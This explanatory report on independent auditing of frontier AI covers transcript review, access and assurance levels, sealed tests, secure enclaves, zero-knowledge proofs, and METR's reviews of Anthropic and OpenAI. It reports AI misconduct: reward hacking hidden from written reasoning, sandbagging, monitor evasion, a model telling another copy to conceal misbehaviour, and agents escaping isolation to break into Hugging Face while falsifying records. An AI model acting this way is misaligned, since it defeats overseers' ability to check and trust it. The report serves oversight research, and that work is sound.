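A model's answers vary from run to run, so each comparison needs enough runs to rule out chance. The auditor must also judge which differences are legitimate, since a model that does better with clearer instructions was not necessarily holding back.

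Finally, the auditor examines how the scorer decides. Many programming benchmarks use automatic tests that check only what the finished program does, and some other benchmarks have an AI model judge the answers. The auditor can give either kind of scorer a set of answers of known quality, including wrong ones, empty ones and correct ones written in an unusual way, and count the scorer's mistakes. The auditor should also ask who decided which runs were cheating, and whether they knew then how their decisions would affect the score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a lenient reader and a strict one could have produced very different time horizons from the same transcripts.

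### Using AI models to read the transcripts

Large evaluations produce more text than people can read, so evaluators increasingly use AI models to read it. A model can read every transcript, which makes rare events much easier to find than in a small sample. METR's AI review of GPT-5 found many cases of cheating, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that it has since improved its automated monitors.

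The drawback is false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and an AI reader flags 90% of the cheating runs but also 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 cheating runs and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The flags are still a great help if people then read the 585 transcripts, but an evaluator who reported 5.85% as the rate of cheating would overstate it almost sixfold. Cursor's figure of 63% also comes from an AI reader's judgements, so its accuracy depends on how often that reader misses cheating and how often it flags honest runs.

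Missed cases are harder to measure. In this example, 10 cheating runs remain among the 9,415 that the AI reader did not flag. People would have to read roughly 2,440 of those transcripts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It takes less work to mix in transcripts that the auditor knows involve cheating and count how many the AI reader catches. This measures how well it detects the kinds of cheating the auditor thought of, but perhaps not new kinds.

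In the UK exercise, the blue team used AI agents to compare transcripts from the suspect models with those of the honest weaker model. The team still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging, because the sandbaggers' mistakes resembled the weaker model's and the honest models' odd behavior looked suspicious. The AI agents had the same evidence as the human readers and no better way to interpret it.

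Cheating used to be easier to spot in a model's written reasoning. *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, METR's 2025 account, describes models that openly spelled out what they were doing. Rogero cites research in which developers penalised models for suspicious reasoning, and the models kept cheating but hid it from the written record. METR credits OpenAI for deciding not to penalise suspicious reasoning in training. Even so, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

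If a developer uses its own model to read the transcripts of another of its models, the two may share training and blind spots, and the check starts to resemble self-review. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so a transcript might contain text that influences the model reading it. Using models from several developers as readers should reduce both risks. People would still have to read the transcripts on which the models disagree and a random sample of those that none of them flagged.

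## How much must an auditor be able to see?

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a model that is on sale, but an auditor can see the transcripts, training records and model files only if the developer shares them. The developer has commercial and security reasons to keep them private. How much it should share depends on the claim being audited and on how much the audit's readers already trust the developer.

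### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a developer states before a release that its new model cannot break into a company's computer network on its own. An auditor can refute such a claim with one successful break-in but cannot prove it, because failed attempts only make it less likely that the ability has gone unnoticed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what outsiders need for this work into access to the model, information about it, and time.

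With the simplest kind of access, called "black-box", the auditor sends the model tasks and reads its answers. Suppose the model tries to break into a test network 300 times and always fails. By the sampling rule for false records, the auditor can be 95% confident that it succeeds in fewer than 1% of such attempts. But if the true rate is 0.5%, an attacker who lets the model try 1,000 times will almost certainly get in. The 300 failures also cover only the instructions the auditor thought of, and better ones might work.

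A model may fail a test because it refused, not because it lacked the ability. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Charnock and colleagues therefore define black-box access to include switching off the filters and using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. They also include access to the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it has found a way into a system but had better not use it, the auditor knows that it did not fail for lack of ability. The written reasoning can leave out things that affected the model's behaviour, though, as when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

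"Grey-box" access shows an auditor some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose the model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question about network attacks once in 500 tries. An auditor who sees only answers would need about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the right one, while an auditor who sees the probabilities needs only one. The probabilities help less with a long task, which has no single right token. Grey-box access also lets the auditor train the model on examples, the method that recovered hidden abilities in the UK's sandbagging contest.

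With "white-box" access, the auditor sees all the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. The auditor can then search systematically for an input that makes the model attempt the break-in, or alter its internal state halfway through the task. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on models whose files are public, in which these methods revealed abilities that questioning alone had not. They report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

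Records answer questions that testing can't:

- Training data. If the developer removed material on hacking, the claim is more plausible, and the auditor can ask how much got past the filter.
- The developer's own tests. Full transcripts show whether its staff tried hard to make the model succeed. Developers sometimes offer much less. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. That is better than silence, but METR could not check it.
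- Settings. The model's standing instructions may forbid hacking, or the released product may give it tools that it lacked in the test.

Staff interviews are not in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, but Brundage and colleagues require them at every level of audit. An auditor could ask the engineers who ran the break-in test what they tried and gave up on, and whether a colleague ever got the model to go further. The auditor can also learn that people follow a written rule only when convenient, which is unlikely to appear in any document. In an embedded assessment, outsiders with employee-like access can keep asking such questions for weeks.

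All of this takes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents are of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read them.

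Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. Someone who sees enough token probabilities can work out details of the model's size and design, and gradients could help a thief reconstruct parts of it. The usual compromise is to let outsiders run their analyses through an interface while the model's files stay on the developer's computers.

Charnock and colleagues group all this into three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with basic information, AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail, and AL3 adds white-box access and full internal reports. They consider AL2 clearly within reach of the leading companies. They also warn that one kind of access can't replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for an auditor who has the entire training set.

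### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access levels describe what an outsider receives, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence the resulting audit can give. AL3 and AAL-3 therefore refer to different things, despite their confusingly similar names.

The AALs grade audits of whole companies, because an accurate assessment of one model can miss risks in how the company operates. The company may use a riskier model internally, or relax a filter the week after the audit. It may connect an otherwise safe model to tools that make it dangerous, or protect its public product carefully while leaving the model's files easy to steal.

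| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Tests one system through its interface, with filters on and off; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Nearly everything the company states, including how it trained the model | In three weeks of testing, nothing suggested that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
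| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests; looks inside the model; reads decision records; interviews staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its own rule for this release |
| AAL-3, high (years) | Watches training runs, releases and major decisions as they happen, with white-box access and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
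| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Sends several independent teams to inspect buildings, chips and records, often unannounced; attacks its own verification methods | That nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them |

An AAL-1 auditor may notice that the model can write working attack code, or that a company's documents contradict its policy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. The conclusion also goes out of date quickly and covers only one system. An AAL-1 auditor of the break-in claim could report that the model failed the tests, but not whether the company's own tests had gone better.

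An AAL-2 audit can uncover negligence and cherry-picked results, because the auditor works mainly from direct evidence and can rerun the company's tests. The auditor also checks whether the tested model and the model customers use behave alike statistically. This is the level at which someone could properly audit the 72% result on 500 programming tasks.

An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment, including large secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues still think that a reader who believes the company would cheat at any opportunity would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

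A determined company can corrupt the evidence an auditor relies on. At AAL-1, the company chooses what to show. At AAL-2, the auditor picks the samples, but from records the company kept, so a company with a secret second version of its model could pass. At AAL-3, the auditor can look anywhere, but mostly through monitoring that runs on the company's own computers.

A hypothetical company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logged jobs and idle time add up to 72 million, no chip-hours are left for a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues call this check compute accounting. An auditor who relies on it must still trust that the company has declared all its chips and has not altered the monitoring to make a secret run appear as idle time.

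AAL-4 auditors try to close both routes. They visit data centres at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and use logging software whose code is open to inspection and mathematically proven correct. Several teams work independently, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing. The company would have to defeat all of these at once. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can, and they suggest an agreement between the United States and China might need it. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion.

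This argument for AAL-4 is plausible, but nobody has yet carried out such an audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes this kind of auditing.

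AAL-2 is probably enough for a bank choosing a coding assistant, since few companies would forge months of records to gain a few points on a benchmark. A government deciding whether to rely on a rival's promise has much more reason to worry about forgery.

### Keeping the test or the model secret

At every level, somebody has to hand over something valuable. Companies in other industries manage this with non-disclosure agreements and "clean teams", whose members see the secrets but stay out of decisions that could exploit them. These arrangements depend on people keeping quiet about what they have seen. Three technical methods instead aim to confirm a test result while some of the secrets stay hidden:

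| Method | What the developer can't see | What the evaluator can't see | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | The questions, unless the model runs on the developer's computers | Nothing, if the developer hands over the model | The organisation that holds the questions and runs the test |
| Protected hardware | The questions and answers | The model's files | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside |
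| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing, in the basic design | The model's files | The mathematics and the software that applies it |

### Sealed test sets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme of blind testing, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST invites organisations to supply unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and developers to submit models (NIST, 2026). The agency runs every model on the same data with the same scoring and publishes the results with a measure of their uncertainty. The data's owner learns how well the models perform its task, and the developers learn how their models compare without receiving the questions.

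The programme started with results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests. In one, models interpret measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons (641 trials). Another covers variations in the human genome (10,000 trials), and in the third, models recognise emergencies in images (3,000 trials). NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks. A test of 10,000 trials can be quite precise. If a model gets 5% wrong, the margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

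A good score shows little more than that the model can do this task on data it very probably hasn't seen. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks or reading the results as an endorsement. Readers also have to trust NIST to guard the data, which it protects under the rules for sensitive but unclassified government information.

Sealing a test also makes its faults harder to find. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them, and a sealed test with the same faults might go on producing wrong scores for years. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could examine a sample of the questions and the scoring, and the organisation that holds the test could publish the auditor's opinion.

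Keeping a test set secret is also hard when testing commercial models. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models on it and is holding the data back so that models can't learn the answers. But when a model runs on its developer's computers, every question reaches those computers in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the questions, and an auditor might be able to check its logs, but neither step rules out an accidental leak into later training.

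### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts everything the program keeps in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, and uses it to sign a statement of which software is running inside. Anyone can check the signature. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Cambridge turn this into a procedure for testing AI models:

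1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. An enclave starts and creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor each compare that hash with the software they expected. If it matches, the developer encrypts the model with the enclave's key, the auditor does the same with the test, and both send them in. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
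4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. Later, customers can use the model inside another enclave, which refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.

Step 6 shows whether customers get the model that the auditor tested, an issue that caused trouble with Meta's leaderboard entry. But the step requires companies to serve customers from enclaves, which few do today. Without it, the signed score applies only to the files the developer submitted.

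Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so they ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same processors cost $2.61 without an enclave, while a GPU cost $0.12 and was about 100 times as fast. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as a GPU, mostly because of the slower processors. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU.

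Newer hardware removes most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on one computer with Nvidia's protection switched on and off. With careful configuration, protection slowed the models by about 1 to 3%. Standard software that they had not adapted ran 30 to 40% slower, because every instruction to the chip travelled through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives similar figures for the same protection, with a slowdown of under 7% for a small model and almost none for a larger one. Neither source shows that the protection withstands attack, and Asad and Grunseid say they did not address that question.

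In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a commercial model of its class, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's files, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the PySyft software. The model ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar subjects, and came from a reserve that MLCommons had never shown to any model. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

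Enclave software normally has to be open, because nobody can tell from a signed hash of a secret program whether the program leaks data. But developers don't want to reveal the code that runs their models. The proposed solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Both sides then approve the run.

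The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting the model to use only open functions would have been too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect some of Google's code, and AVERI accepted that. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement about what was running. Google made the model, owned the computers and supplied part of the proof, so an evaluator who suspected it of stealing the questions would still have to trust it. However, a leak could now hardly happen without deliberate cheating. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose these limits and plan to reduce them.

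It was still a large advance on 2024, when OpenMined, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 model, with five rows of data. Trask and colleagues think computing cost is no longer the main obstacle. Lawyers and engineers still have to negotiate agreements and review code for every test.

Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by watching patterns in the encrypted memory. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an auditor could run the same test on chips from several makers, so that forging a result would mean breaking all of them. But then the model and the questions would sit in several enclaves, and breaking any one would expose them.

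A signed score also leaves out much of what an auditor looks for. If the enclave releases only one number, nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated, so any check for cheating has to be built into the test program. Letting the evaluator see the answers, as AVERI did, solves that problem but reveals more about the model. The chip's signature also doesn't show whether the test was well designed.

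### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could use one to prove a model's test score while keeping its weights, the numbers set in training, secret.

The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to one model. Software then converts the model into a long list of arithmetic steps and produces two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the model on the test questions and, for each answer, makes a proof that a model with the published hash gives this answer to this question. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers. If the developer wants to keep the answers private as well as the weights, a further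 proof can confirm the total without revealing them. Later, a customer who suspects that the developer has switched to a cheaper model can demand a proof that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash.

The surprising part is that checking takes so much less work than the calculation. Proof systems of this kind express the calculation as polynomials, formulas such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1, and a false calculation gives a different polynomial from a true one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the checker compares them at one random point out of *N*, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most

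*d* / *N*.

With *d* at a billion and *N* at a realistic 10⁷⁶, the chance is one in 10⁶⁷. The checker compares a few numbers and doesn't need to see the weights.

Making the proof is the expensive part:

| Model | Weights | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (South and colleagues) | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 15 KB | 0.03 seconds |
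| nanoGPT, a toy language model (South and colleagues) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, using a later system, zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds |

The nanoGPT proof covers a single token, and the key for making it is 219 GB. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for Llama-2-7B. The two models' figures come from different machines, but the improvement is clearly very large, since Llama-2-7B has 28,000 times as many weights as nanoGPT.

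Proof systems are still far too slow for leading models. Proving 500 short answers from Llama-2-7B at 6.5 minutes each would take about 54 hours. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites another system that needs 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model. At that rate, 500 answers of 2,000 tokens would take nearly five years on one machine. Adding processors helps only up to a point. *zkComposer* (2026) describes one proof system that stops getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads are waiting for data from memory. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses technical tools for governing AI, concludes that proofs for the largest models still need research, and none of the four vendors it covers offers them.

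Researchers are trying several ways to speed up these proofs. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) splits the model into layers and proves each one separately, so that many machines can share the work. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. An auditor with little time could check only the most important layers, but complete assurance requires checking all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster method in which the developer commits to every intermediate number in the calculation and then reveals the numbers along one path through the model. This takes milliseconds but covers only that path. The package is about 3.4 MB and includes some of the weights, so a developer who wants to hide everything can't use this method.

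According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof of a model's score on given text shows the auditor that the committed weights produce that score and reveals nothing else about the weights. The auditor doesn't learn how the developer trained them. South and colleagues accept that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In their basic design the test questions are public, so a developer could train a model on the answers, publish its hash and correctly prove a perfect score. Publishing only a hash of the questions would hide them, but then readers couldn't judge what the score means.

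For a programming test, a proof of the 72% would have to cover both how the model wrote the 500 answers and how the hidden tests were run on them. South and colleagues consider it much harder to prove that code works while keeping the code private. For now, a developer could publish the 500 answers along with the proofs and let an auditor run the tests.

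## What happened when outsiders checked the work of AI companies?

Outsiders examined the work of Anthropic and OpenAI several times during 2026. METR took part in most of these reviews, sometimes with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The companies had invited the reviewers and could influence what they saw and published, so the terms of each review matter almost as much as its findings.

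### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews are closer to an audit than METR's other work is, because Anthropic makes the claim and gathers the evidence, and METR checks whether the evidence supports the claim.

The reviews began with a trial in 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion, but said that METR had to assume Anthropic's good faith on many claims and that METR's methods would not hold up against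 a developer who tried to game the review. The 2026 reviews also depended on trusting Anthropic, which still supplied nearly all the internal evidence.

In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, so METR published two reviews, one for each version, with an appendix on how they differed.

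METR then examined another claim in Anthropic's February risk report, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people inside the company used the model, which METR thought was very weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also addressed only the complete automation of research, overlooking the possibility that AI could speed research up a great deal before that.

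METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. METR therefore thought the claim was true but unsupported by Anthropic's report. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with the claim would think better of the report than METR did.

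METR also wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it recommends the original, which assesses the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because if reviewers publish only their opinion of the corrected text, readers may never learn about the miscounted answer or how much Anthropic's first version needed fixing.

By the autumn METR disagreed with Anthropic about something more important. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. That threshold is meant to flag approaching danger while there is still time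 to act, which only works if the company notices when its models cross it.

On the same day, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI explained much of the change. It said that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. If the pace was already rising during those two years, that comparison alone would support somewhat less than a doubling since the year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's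 conclusions matched his own but that the size of the effect was hard to pin down.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's publications. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the withheld material. METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. According to Scripps News, the redactions still kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and METR's staff disagreed on some points. Readers therefore have a rough estimate but can't check the figures behind it.

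Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that METR received everything relevant. The review also appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered, roughly the usual interval between major releases. A review that takes this long can improve the next risk report, but it comes too late to influence decisions about the models it examined.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000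 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which is a fair one, though a company might welcome an answer that blames the test. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

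On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their draft reports pointed out what this selection might miss. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, bringing the total to about 1,300. It chose these by a simple rule, which was to include any agent known to have used the agents' main communication channel. This was an improvement because the earlier set could contain only the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI had thought to search for.

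METR also checked how complete the new set was. It drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find each one in the transcripts. It estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the channel's traffic, but that it had a little over 90% of the activity because many transcripts had gaps. Accountants use a similar method when they start from a record outside the files under examination and check whether the files contain everything they should.

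METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended, and METR judged that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs have this problem. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records, all of them small in scale as far as METR could tell.

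The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model, to search and summarise them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with some errors. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and so described malicious behaviour too kindly. METR saw no sign that the model had deliberately misled it, but could not rule this out. METR could not have done the work in the time available without AI help.

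In July METR had published its own view of what a full investigation of such an incident needs. The Hugging Face inquiry fell well short of it:

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
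| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the agreed questions did not cover training |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI said that it had blocked its own researchers from using the internal model too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR's team could not change the circumstances to see whether the model behaved differently.

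The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures on the length of the transcripts and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's general comments on the draft.

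METR also admits in a footnote that, while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, the investigators were aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. Accountants would call this influence a threat to independence, and METR disclosed it without removing it. The disclosure is unusually frank, but it doesn't identify the affected passages, so readers can't correct for them. An omitted finding could do much more harm than a softened adjective, and METR's assurance wouldn't cover it because it applies only to the claims METR published.

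Critics thought that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, withheld the main model and left the investigators dependent on a model that had taken part. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and need not invite METR again. The same critic suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team come back for more data after the team complained about gaps. The critics are right that METR lacked an auditor's independence, but the published findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI did not use its redactions simply to protect its reputation.

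METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, planned remedies or handling of the incident. OpenAI published its own report, which METR did not see beforehand and did not verify.

### Embedded assessments

An outsider who tests a model through an interface can't tell whether the company's internal alarms work, whether anyone reads them, or what the company lets its own AI agents do. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this lets evaluators follow up unexpected findings and find weaknesses before they cause an incident. It may also be safer for the company than sending material out,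 because the evaluators can work on its premises and computers.

Regulators have long used on-site inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production. A bank can't turn away an examiner, but an AI developer decides whether to admit an evaluator. An evaluator who works alongside the company's staff for months also poses a greater familiarity threat.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, under stricter terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact.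 The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

#### The September commitments

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues also count Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as broadly supportive, though Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

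Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test its models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

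Accenture has plenty of staff and experience with business customers, but its independence is open to question. Anthropic pays it directly, although AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long run. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions, which Accenture would probably fail, was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company.

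#### The dispute over publication

The negotiations that followed were largely about who would control the findings. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets and worried that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. This is a real difficulty because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of how OpenAI trained the internal model in the Hugging Face incident are valuable to its competitors, but they may also explain why the agents behaved as they did.

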